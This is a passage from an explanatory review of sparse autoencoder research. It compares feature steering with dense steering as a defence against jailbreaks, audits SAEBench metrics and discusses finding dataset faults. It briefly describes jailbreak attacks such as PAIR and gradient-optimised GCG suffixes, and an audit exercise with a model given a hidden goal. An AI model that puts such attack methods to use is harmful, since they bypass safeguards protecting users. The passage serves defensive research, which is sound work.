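The bracketed term equals x because it is the reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. The remaining term, Ds = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, is the same vector for every prompt and token.

For example, if two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), shifting the first by +2 and the second by −1 moves the activation by 2 × (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, −0.8). The move is the same wherever the activation started and whether or not the two features were active.

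In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) derive this result for their own steering method and check it on four models. Running the SAE and adding the precomputed vector gave steered activations that differed by less than two parts in ten million on average. Running the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long, so an operator who has settled on the features can discard it.

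Dense steering can therefore make every change that a fixed feature shift can make at the same layer, so the best dense vector is at least as good as the best vector built from features. An SAE can still help find a good vector when data is limited. A vector built from a few directions that the SAE learned from a large amount of text has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the steering examples.

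The algebra does not cover every kind of feature steering. Clamping feature j at a value a changes the activation by (a − zⱼ)dⱼ, so the direction is fixed but the amount depends on the token. If the feature already equals a on some token, the activation there doesn't change. Switching off several features subtracts zⱼdⱼ for each of them, so the direction of the change also varies from token to token.

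### CC-Delta's paired prompts

In February 2026, Assogba and colleagues at Apple and ETH Zurich published the strongest positive result for feature steering. Their method, CC-Delta, is meant to undo a jailbreak's effect on how the model processes a request. It starts with pairs of prompts in which the same harmful request appears once alone and once inside a jailbreak.

1. Encode both prompts with an SAE, and keep only the tokens of the request itself, which appear in both.
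2. For each feature, subtract its average value inside the jailbreak from its average value in the plain request.
3. Discard features that differ in more than 95% of pairs, because such a change probably comes from the wrapper's template. Then use a statistical test to discard features that don't change consistently in one direction.
4. Rank the remaining features by the size of their median difference divided by its standard deviation, and keep the top n.
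5. While the model runs, add to each of these features its average difference, multiplied by a strength α.

Suppose feature A differs by 1, 2 and 3 in three pairs, and feature B by −1, 0 and 9. B's average difference is larger (2.7 against 2), so a plain average would give B more weight. CC-Delta would rank B below A because B's median difference is 0 and its high average comes from a single pair.

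If CC-Delta kept every feature, its vector would be the difference between the average reconstructions of the plain and jailbroken requests. For an accurate SAE, that is close to the ordinary dense vector, which is the difference between the average activations, so any advantage must come from what the method leaves out. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this. Steering got worse when Assogba and colleagues compared whole prompts instead of their matching tokens, and also when they ranked features by average difference alone. With both changes, the model became safe but nearly useless. Computing the dense vector from matching tokens eliminated its effect on safety.

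They trained on 2,020 pairs from five wrapper attacks. The test added seven attack types that were not in training, six of which rewrite the request instead of wrapping it. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. To compare methods fairly, they took each method's safest setting among those that cost no more than a fixed number of points on any of three measures: MMLU, instruction following and fluency. The dense vector used the same prompts and the same layer as CC-Delta. With a limit of ten points, the safety scores were:

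| Model | No defence | Dense vector | CC-Delta | Reminder in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 64.1 |

CC-Delta beat the dense vector on all four models, but the margin ranged from 0.4 to 13 points. On Gemma 2 9B, the dense vector did better on the attack types used in training, so CC-Delta led overall only because it did better on unfamiliar ones. On Qwen, a more elaborate dense method that adjusts every layer scored 68.8, which reduces CC-Delta's lead from 13 points to less than two.

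The gap was wider against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt based on the target's answers. With a limit of 25 points, Llama's safety score was 67 with CC-Delta, 18 with the dense vector and 17 with no defence. With the ten-point limit, the four models scored only 25 to 36 with CC-Delta, so a mild version of the defence doesn't stop PAIR.

The selection rule may favour CC-Delta slightly. CC-Delta is tuned by both the number of features and the strength, while the dense vector is tuned only by strength, so CC-Delta has more settings from which to pick the best. On Llama, the chosen dense setting left safety and utility almost unchanged. The effect of dense steering changed abruptly with strength on that model, and a finer search might have found a useful strength between those tested.

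Methods that don't change the model's activations were also competitive. The last column of the table shows results for adding a short reminder to the prompt to be responsible. On Llama, the reminder was safer than CC-Delta and did not lower scores on the utility measures. On the other three models, CC-Delta was safer but lowered instruction-following scores by seven to nine points.

Assogba and colleagues also screened prompts with OpenAI's moderation service, which gave safety scores of 79 to 84 on the main attacks and 36 to 39 against PAIR. These scores beat CC-Delta's at the ten-point limit on every model. However, their utility figures for the filter come from the undefended model, so they don't account for any harmless prompts the filter would have blocked. CC-Delta can reach much higher safety scores than the filter, up to 99, but its answers at that level are mostly unreadable.

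CC-Delta's success doesn't depend on anyone understanding the features. The top-ranked feature on Llama has a label about freedom of speech, which seems relevant, but others in the top 25 have labels about musicians, healthy drinks and Java programming. All 25 became less active inside a jailbreak. The researchers avoided selecting features by label and found that effective steering often needed tens or hundreds of features. They suggest that AxBench and O'Brien and colleagues got poor results because they used only a handful of features and may have relied too much on labels. The point about labels applies to AxBench but not to O'Brien and colleagues, who measured each feature's effect on refusals before choosing. Neither reconstruction error nor sparsity reliably predicted which of 13 Gemma SAEs would steer best.

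### What to hold equal

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (July 2026), Luo, Liang and Xuan reported a less favourable comparison. They asked whether features change refusal more efficiently than a dense vector, and found that the answer depends on what the comparison holds equal.

One way to compare two steering methods is to choose settings that change the behaviour equally and then compare the damage. Another is to match the size of the perturbation, ‖x′ − x‖/‖x‖, which is the change in the activation relative to its original length. An experiment by Luo and colleagues, which increased refusal in Gemma 2 9B, shows how much the results can depend on this choice. Without steering, the model gave harmful answers to 91% of the test prompts and scored 70% on GSM8K.

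| Size of perturbation | Harmful answers, dense | Harmful answers, SAE | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 36% | 17% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.30 | 29% | 12% | 68% | 40% |
| 0.42 | 18% | 5% | 68% | 14% |

Within each row, the SAE prevents more harm. But the SAE in the first row and the dense vector in the last row have almost the same effect (17% and 18%), and at those settings GSM8K accuracy is 51% with the SAE and 68% with the dense vector. The second comparison is the relevant one for an operator, because users notice harmful answers and wrong sums, not the length of a vector inside the model.

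Perturbation size is more useful for testing the scientific claim that features allow precise control, producing a large effect from a small internal change. Luo and colleagues tested this mainly by measuring how much each method weakened refusal on Gemma 2 9B. The SAE looked clearly more efficient than a dense vector applied at every layer.

Comparing an SAE that steers one layer with a dense method that steers many is unfair even when the total perturbation is equal. If the dense method spreads a total change of 0.30 evenly over 30 layers, each layer changes by only 0.01, while the SAE makes the full 0.30 change at its one layer. Luo and colleagues therefore added a dense vector at the SAE's own layer.

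They also matched the subspace, meaning the set of directions in which each method can move the activation. They kept only the part of the dense vector that can be built from the chosen features' directions. For instance, if those directions covered only the horizontal axis, the vector (3, 4) would become (3, 0) and keep 60% of its length. In the experiment, the dense vector kept between 68% and 84% of its length.

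These are the SAE's leads over each baseline, in percentage points of prompts where the intervention produced a readable harmful answer:

| Dense baseline | Small perturbation | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer | +9.4 | +10.4 | +6.6 |
| SAE's layer only | −3.4 | −5.8 | −28.6 |
| SAE's layer and subspace | −0.6 | −3.7 | −20.4 |

The SAE outperformed the dense vector when the two acted at different layers, but did worse when they acted at the same layer. All the differences except the −0.6 are larger than chance would explain. At the largest perturbation, the SAE also scored 12 points lower on GSM8K than the same-layer vector. Luo and colleagues still conclude that sparse features are more precise for removing a behaviour and dense vectors are better for adding it. Their same-layer results on Gemma 2 9B contradict the claim about removal.

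That table counts only readable unsafe answers because safety classifiers can label nonsense unsafe. Luo and colleagues required each counted answer to be labelled unsafe by the classifier and to pass a coherence check, which looks for very short, repetitive or garbled text. A person read 30 answers that were labelled unsafe but failed the check, and found no meaningful harmful content in any of them.

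Even this check can miss failures. On Gemma 2 2B, one SAE setting produced readable unsafe answers to 48% of prompts according to the first classifier, but only 0.8% according to the stricter HarmBench classifier. GSM8K accuracy was also 44 to 50 points lower with the SAE than with dense steering. On Gemma 2 9B, the same-layer dense vector did better than the SAE according to both classifiers.

Sparse changes can also harm a model's performance. Switching off a large set of random features in Gemma 2 9B hardly affected refusals but cut GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 38%.

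Luo and colleagues also report a large SAE lead on two other models, but there they compare it only with dense steering at every layer. On Llama 3.1 8B the lead was 30 to 38 points. On Gemma 2 27B, the SAE had a larger effect than any dense setting they tried, with a smaller perturbation and more readable text. They could not measure how much steering harmed that model's abilities, because they ran it in a compressed form that did badly on GSM8K and MMLU even without steering. Both leads may depend on the choice of layers, since the lead on Gemma 2 9B did not hold up once they applied dense steering at the same layer as the SAE.

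### How both studies can be right

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Gemma 2 9B is the only model on which both tested a dense vector at the SAE's layer. In that comparison, Assogba and colleagues found that the dense vector and SAE steering performed almost equally, while Luo and colleagues found that the dense vector performed better.

Luo and colleagues and CC-Delta also use the SAE for different purposes. Luo and colleagues chose features by their similarity to the dense refusal direction, so that both methods would have the same target. The SAE is then only another way to steer towards a target the dense method has already found. CC-Delta uses the SAE to find a different target, by filtering out changes that are inconsistent across prompt pairs. For fixed shifts, the algebra shows that any advantage must come from the choice of target. So an SAE can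 be useful for choosing a steering vector even if steering through its features is no better than dense steering.

Other differences could also matter. CC-Delta adds a fixed shift, while Luo and colleagues switched features off to weaken refusal and amplified them to strengthen it. For Gemma 2 9B, CC-Delta used an SAE with about 131,000 features and Luo and colleagues used one with about 16,000. Much of CC-Delta's lead appeared on attack types absent from its training data, which Luo and colleagues didn't set out to test.

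Llama 3.1 8B is the hardest case to judge. CC-Delta beat a dense vector at the same layer, so a layer mismatch can't explain its result, but the dense vectors were weak in both studies. Luo and colleagues' vector never affected more than 6% of answers, even at more than twice the perturbation of the SAE, and the one in the CC-Delta study had no effect within the ten-point limit. Both vectors were differences between average activations. In AxBench, a dense vector trained directly on examples steered much better than one made this way. Training such a vector on CC-Delta's 2,020 pairs would show whether the SAE captures something that a well-made dense vector misses.

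### Inserting an SAE without steering

Steering through an SAE can change the activation in two ways, because the experimenter alters some features and the SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly. Adding the reconstruction error e back removes the second change, since the reconstruction x̂ plus e equals the original activation x. O'Brien and colleagues and Assogba and colleagues added the error back, while He and colleagues added the feature's direction directly to the activation. Reconstruction error therefore can't explain the refusals in any of these three studies.

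Without the error term, later layers receive x̂ instead of x, and that alone can affect safety. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced one layer's activations with their reconstructions, without any steering, in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The median success rate of GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to optimise a suffix, fell from 55% to 19%. For BEAST, which searches for suffixes without gradients, it fell from 19% to 10%.

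According to the paper's main text, these attacks were optimised against the model under test, including the SAE. But a figure caption gives the same numbers for suffixes optimised against the original model and then tried on the modified one, which would be an easier test for the defence.

Fewer successful attacks may not mean more refusals. An attack suffix is finely tuned, and an SAE's rough reconstruction may lose the details that make it work, or may make the answer too poor to count as harmful. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, Saiyed and colleagues tried suffixes from unmodified models against SAEs of different sparsity. With about 11 active features per token, 0.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 21.2% at 310 features. The SAEs that kept the least information blocked the most attacks, which is consistent with the suffix losing necessary detail. The effect on ordinary performance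 depended on the layer, and middle layers gave the best balance between blocking attacks and preserving performance.

O'Brien and colleagues had run a similar check on ordinary abilities. With the SAE in place and no feature clamped, Phi-3's MMLU score fell by two points and its GSM8K score rose by three, small changes compared with the effects of clamping. They did not report refusal rates for that condition. Any study that leaves out the error term needs those rates, because the SAE alone might reduce jailbreaks, and researchers could wrongly attribute that reduction to a refusal feature.

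## How reliable the standard benchmarks are

Researchers who design a new kind of SAE usually compare it with older kinds on a standard set of tests, not on jobs such as flagging unsafe queries. The most common set is *SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, who wanted measures closer to what SAE users care about than reconstruction error. They tested more than 200 SAEs of seven types. In 2026, two studies gave reasons to doubt that the scores reflect how good an SAE is.

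### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench has eight measures. One is loss recovered, and another looks for a single known fault, in which a feature such as "starts with S" stays inactive on some words because a more specific feature has taken over. These are the other six:

| Measure | What the test does | Closest practical use |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Trains probes on one, two or five features for 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language | Detecting a known concept |
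| Automated descriptions | A language model describes a feature, then uses the description to predict which texts activate it | Searching a list of named features |
| RAVEL | Changes one fact about a city or person while trying to leave other facts alone | Precise editing of behaviour |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes features for an unwanted signal from a biased classifier | Repairing a classifier |
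| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes the features for one class and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse | None directly |
| Unlearning | Suppresses features to remove knowledge of dangerous biology | Making a model safer to release |

Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing as a diagnostic test and acknowledge that methods without an SAE do better on several of the tasks. A high score therefore suggests that one SAE is better than another, but it is not a reason to use that SAE instead of a dense probe.

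Some scores are easy to misread. In RAVEL, the experimenter copies selected feature values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5.

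The test of automated descriptions has a similar problem. The judge sees 14 texts for each feature, ten of them chosen at random. If none of those ten activates the feature, a judge that always predicts "inactive" is right 71% of the time.

One of SAEBench's main findings is that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries, reconstruct activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but do better on several other measures, including SCR and TPP. The value of this finding depends on whether those measures are reliable.

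### Removing gender from a profession classifier

SCR automates SHIFT, the method by which Marks and other researchers switched off a profession classifier's gender features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) turned it into a score. For nurses and professors, the test works as follows:

1. Collect short biographies in a biased set, which has only female nurses and male professors, and a balanced set, which has all four combinations.
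2. Train a probe on the biased set to tell nurses from professors. Gender predicts the answer perfectly there, so the probe can rely on it.
3. Train another probe to predict gender, and find the N features that contribute most to its predictions.
4. Set those features to zero and measure the profession probe's accuracy on the balanced set.
5. Calculate how much of the possible improvement this achieved:

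score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

Suppose an SAE has four features, "hospital", "lecture", "she" and "he", each with the value 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise. The biased probe predicts "nurse" when this total is positive and "professor" when it is negative:

hospital − lecture + 2 × she − 2 × he

| Biography | No removal | Remove "she" | Remove "she" and "he" | Remove all four |
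|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 3, right | 1, right | 1, right | 0, a guess |
| Male nurse | −1, wrong | −1, wrong | 1, right | 0, a guess |
| Female professor | 1, wrong | −1, right | −1, right | 0, a guess |
| Male professor | −3, right | −3, right | −1, right | 0, a guess |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 100% | 50% |

If an unbiased probe would get everything right, the SCR score is 0.5 after one removal, 1 after two and 0 after four. The features are equally good in every case, but the score changes because N, the number of features removed, may be smaller or larger than the number of features that represent gender.

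TPP applies the same kind of removal to several classes. If removing the features for accountants lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points for the accountant probe and by an average of 2 points for the other professions' probes, the score is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18.

### Five runs on the same SAE

In May 2026, David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, published an audit of it, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit covers the measures in the table above except unlearning. It also covers a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

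Chanin first ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on one of Google's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The SAE stayed the same, so any variation came from the test. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score. The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, before we can conclude with 95% confidence that they really differ. This gap is 3.93 times the standard deviation.

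| Measure | Average score | Variation between runs | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

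For TPP at N = 50, the smallest reliable gap is almost as large as the score, so one run per SAE is nearly useless for comparing SAEs. The 23% variation makes TPP look worse relative to SCR than it is, because TPP's average is close to zero. The smallest reliable gap for SCR at N = 500 is about the same. The noise also depends on the SAE. On three others, TPP at N = 50 varied by 18%, 7.3% and 5.7%.

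RAVEL's 0.2% also masks some variation, because its two parts varied by 2.8% and 2.5% but offset each other. In runs where the edits changed the intended fact more often, they evidently also disturbed the other facts more.

### Scores tracked through training

A benchmark also has to distinguish between SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, much like the versions researchers compare when they tune a design. He trained each version from three random starting points and scored it repeatedly during training. Only seven of 34 scores separated the four versions more clearly than chance would. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from probing on the 113 datasets, and one was RAVEL. On several others, including SCR and TPP at N = 10, a different version scored best from each of the three starting points, so a researcher who trained each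 version once would have picked one largely by luck.

The measures also produced different rankings. Chanin compared these using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between measures was 0.08 across these similar SAEs and 0.44 across four SAEs with very different designs, so SAEBench is more consistent when the differences between SAEs are large.

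Reconstruction error distinguished between the SAEs best, which makes it convenient for tuning. However, lower error can still come from worse features.

Chanin trained the four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at up to 28 checkpoints. When N was 50 or more, SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs as training went on. At N = 10, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell for two. Taken at face value, the falling scores mean that training makes an SAE worse.

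That is unlikely but possible. Training reduces reconstruction error, and concepts could become more scattered in the process. Karvonen and colleagues suspect a similar effect in larger SAEs. For most SAE types, SCR scores fall as the dictionary grows, perhaps because general features split into narrower ones. Determining whether a lower score reflects a worse SAE or a flawed metric requires SAEs of known quality.

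### Synthetic data with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations made from 16,384 known feature directions. Some of these features can be active only when a more general one is, as "pig" implies "mammal". They call the benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test", because an SAE that fails on data made to fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model.

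In the audit, Chanin used the data to test the measures. He trained 35 SAEs of five types, each with 4,096 features, and matched each SAE direction to a different true direction. An SAE's true quality is the average cosine similarity of these pairs. He also built a perfect dictionary, which has a quality of 1, from 4,096 of the true directions with exactly the right values.

He then recreated three of the tests with artificial concepts, such as whether true feature 1,347 is active. RAVEL and automated descriptions need real text or a real language model, so this method can't check them. These are the rank correlations between each score and true quality across the 35 trained SAEs:

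| Measure | Few features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one true feature | 0.70 (k = 1) | 0.76 (k = 4) | 0.49 (k = 16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (N = 10) | 0.46 (N = 100) | 0.60 (N = 500) |
| SCR | 0.65 (N = 10) | −0.15 (N = 100) | −0.64 (N = 500) |

Better SAEs generally got lower SCR scores at N = 500. This setting removes about an eighth of the dictionary, and Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their results changed there. They based their main conclusions on N = 20 and found consistent patterns from N = 5 to N = 50. But the correlation in Chanin's test was already −0.31 at N = 50, within that range.

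Even at N = 10, where SCR tracked quality fairly well, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The nurse example suggests a possible reason. If a perfect dictionary represents the unwanted signal with one or two features, removing ten also removes eight or nine others, some of which may help predict the right answer. An SAE that spreads the signal over ten features would lose fewer useful features.

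Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data, and SCR's correlation at N = 10 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and swapping the best and worst of five turns a correlation of 1 into −0.6.

TPP had no relation to true quality at N = 10, but it correlated with quality (0.42) on a control task where Chanin expected no relation. The control task covered true features beyond the 4,096 that an SAE of this size could be expected to learn. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both SCR and TPP, although the *SAE Bench* software page still listed them in May 2026.

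Sparse probing did best, but SAEs of different quality can all score near its maximum. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting a single true feature, while true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can be accurate with a poor feature because it sets its own threshold. Suppose one SAE's feature has the value 5 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and another's has the values 5 and 1. The second feature describes the concept badly because it is never off, but a threshold of 3 gives perfect accuracy with either, so the test can't rank the two SAEs. Harder tasks or fewer features leave more room for differences.

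### A repeatable score for a broken SAE

Low variation between runs means only that a test gives the same answer each time. If the test ignores part of the SAE, it will ignore that part in every run. Chanin demonstrated this on a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B by shuffling the decoder, so that each feature got another feature's direction. As a further control, he gave an SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold to keep the usual number of features active. He used reduced versions of some tests, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones:

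| Measure | Intact SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Newer sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling ruins an SAE for steering, because turning up a "refusal" feature would push the model in an unrelated direction. Sparse probing and automated descriptions use only the encoder, so their scores don't change. That doesn't matter for detection, which also uses only the encoder, but it means these scores are no evidence that a feature will steer well. RAVEL and SCR clearly detect the damage, so SCR can distinguish a working SAE from a broken one even though it ranks working SAEs badly.

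The last column gives a more realistic baseline for the scores. Random weights reach about 0.74 on sparse probing, rather than 0.5, because a few of the many random features will correlate with any given label. They score 0.694 on automated descriptions, close to the 0.71 a judge would get by always predicting "inactive".

### SAEs with random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE has to be learned for it to score well. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

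- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random, while the thresholds and the feature directions are learned.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on automated descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). However, the figures come from different baselines. These are the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs:

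| Version | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on probing but not on RAVEL, where it scored little above 0.5, the score for an edit that changes nothing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on RAVEL but was clearly worse at probing with five features. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features had description scores above 0.7.

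The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random, because its features can move away from their random starting directions. If r is a feature's starting direction and t is any perpendicular direction, both of length 1, the feature can move to 0.8r + 0.6t and stay within the limit. Its similarity to t is then 0.6, compared with a typical value of about 0.02 for two random directions in Gemma's activation space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature restricted in this way has practically no chance of matching a given true feature exactly. But it can always match one partially, and that may be enough to edit a fact.

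Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The other comparisons don't establish a tie, because with only three runs, a moderate difference can easily go undetected. RAVEL scores are also of little use at the other two sites tested, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, about what an edit with no effect would score.

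The paper's conclusion became milder between versions, and the results support the milder one better. In the original abstract, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised version, they conclude that the usual scores can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they describe the work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs in general.

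In Chanin's audit, an SAE with random weights did much worse than the intact one on most of the measures, so those measures can detect an SAE that has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues randomised only one part of the SAE and trained the rest, which could learn to compensate. A good score is therefore evidence that some part of the SAE has learned something, but not that the individual feature directions are right.

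Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs on untrained and trained models often score similarly on description and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues also found only a small difference in description scores on Pythia-1B, but SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR.

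Good probing scores may not require SAE training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a dictionary taken from the matrix that Gemma 3 4B uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores. On four of SAEBench's probing datasets, this dictionary achieved 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's accuracy above chance. The dictionary isn't random, since the language model learned the matrix, but the result suggests that sparse probing scores reflect little of what SAE training adds.

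Some later studies use stricter comparisons. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of SAEs trained from different random seeds with that of random dictionaries. When training was short, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to satellite data, includes a frozen-decoder baseline. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results for probing on 113 tasks and RAVEL over five training runs.

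### Unlearning, unsafe queries and refusal

Chanin's audit leaves out the unlearning test, the SAEBench test that most resembles a safety application, because it needs chat models. The other tests use base models, which have not been trained as assistants.

The unlearning test uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from the WMDP benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues look for features that are often active on related biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these features activates, they set it to a negative value. They try 16 combinations of settings and discard any that reduce accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as US history and computer science, to 99% or less. The SAE's score comes from the remaining combination with the lowest accuracy on the dangerous questions.

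Picking the best of 16 settings favours lucky results. More importantly, the unrelated subjects don't include ordinary biology, so an SAE could score well by making the model worse at all biology. Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions also don't prove that the knowledge is gone, since the model might still explain the same facts in open-ended answers. Karvonen and colleagues also note that Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge to be tested on only one of the existing unlearning datasets.

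Unlearning concerns what a model knows, not whether it recognises harmful intent or refuses. A model may refuse to share dangerous biology it still knows, or help with fraud after losing that knowledge. SAEBench's own datasets are mainly biographies, product reviews, news, parliamentary records, computer code and facts about cities and Nobel laureates. They include no harmful requests, jailbreaks or wrongly refused questions. The probing tasks also draw their training and test examples from the same datasets, so they don't measure how well a probe transfers to new sources. The SAE probes for harmful intent did worst on such transfer.

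A test for unsafe queries would be fairly easy to add to SAEBench, which already trains probes on labelled text. A refusal test would take more work because its labels have to come from each chat model's own responses.

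## Finding problems that nobody has labelled

Searching a dataset or a model for unknown faults is a downstream task in DeepMind's sense, but it is harder to score than detection or steering because the experimenter has to know the answer, or be able to check it later, without the searcher knowing it.

### Scoring a search

The most direct method is to plant a fault, as in the exercise with a model trained to have a hidden goal. The score can be the share of attempts that find it, or the time and computing power a successful search takes. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that human auditors can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh as often as the experimenter likes. With either kind of auditor, planted faults may not resemble those that arise naturally.

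When no fault has been planted, the experimenter can turn each finding into a prediction and check it on new data. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) does this for claims about how two models differ. A judge model compares the two models' answers to new prompts and marks whether the claimed behaviour is stronger in one of them. A claim's frequency is the share of answer pairs where the judge finds such a difference, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs where the behaviour is stronger in the model the claim names.

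Suppose we compare two models on 500 new prompts. The claim "model A gives more dangerous advice" applies to 50 of them and is right every time. The claim "model A is friendlier" applies to all 500 but is right for only 275. A single score that subtracts wrong cases from right ones would give both claims 50. Reporting frequency (10% and 100%) and accuracy (100% and 55%) separately shows that the first claim rarely applies but is reliable, and that the second is only slightly better than chance.

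Such predictions test only what a method found. Measuring what it missed requires faults that the experimenter already knows about.

### Question marks, full stops and grammar

While preparing their test of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated the harmless Alpaca prompts from the harmful HarmBench ones, and one of these seemed to be a feature for question marks. When they read the data, they found that only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. Because the fault was in the text, the SAE didn't need to belong to the model they wanted to probe, so a small model with an SAE can be used to check data intended for a larger one.

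Kantamneni and colleagues found two faults in a similar way. The first was in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature with an AUROC of 0.76 seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it contradicted a "grammatical" label did look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted the label on 25% of them. Some of those verdicts may be wrong, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels when CoLA's creators checked them.

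The second fault was in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature with an AUROC of 0.82 was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probes read only the last token, which was more often a full stop in the AI texts and a space in the human texts.

The researchers then reproduced both findings without an SAE. An ordinary logistic regression also picked out ungrammatical sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical. For the ChatGPT dataset, they ran the regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it scored punctuation highest.

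A dense probe can reveal the same faults as the SAE, but the researchers already knew what to look for when they used it, so the result doesn't show that the probe would have revealed them first. A fairer test would give the SAE to one group and the probe to another, then count the faults each group finds in a day. The SAE might do better when a dataset has several faults. A dense probe combines what it has learned into one score, so its top examples may show only the strongest pattern, while an SAE can have separate features for punctuation, brackets and text length.

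On CoLA, the single feature was also better at spotting wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels and scored them against the language models' labels. The feature, a 128-feature SAE probe and the logistic regression were about equally accurate overall. On the sentences with wrong labels, the feature did best and the regression worst, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. This fits the original argument that sparse probes should handle wrong labels better, and it makes the feature more useful for finding suspicious labels than for judging grammar.

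### Searching large collections of text

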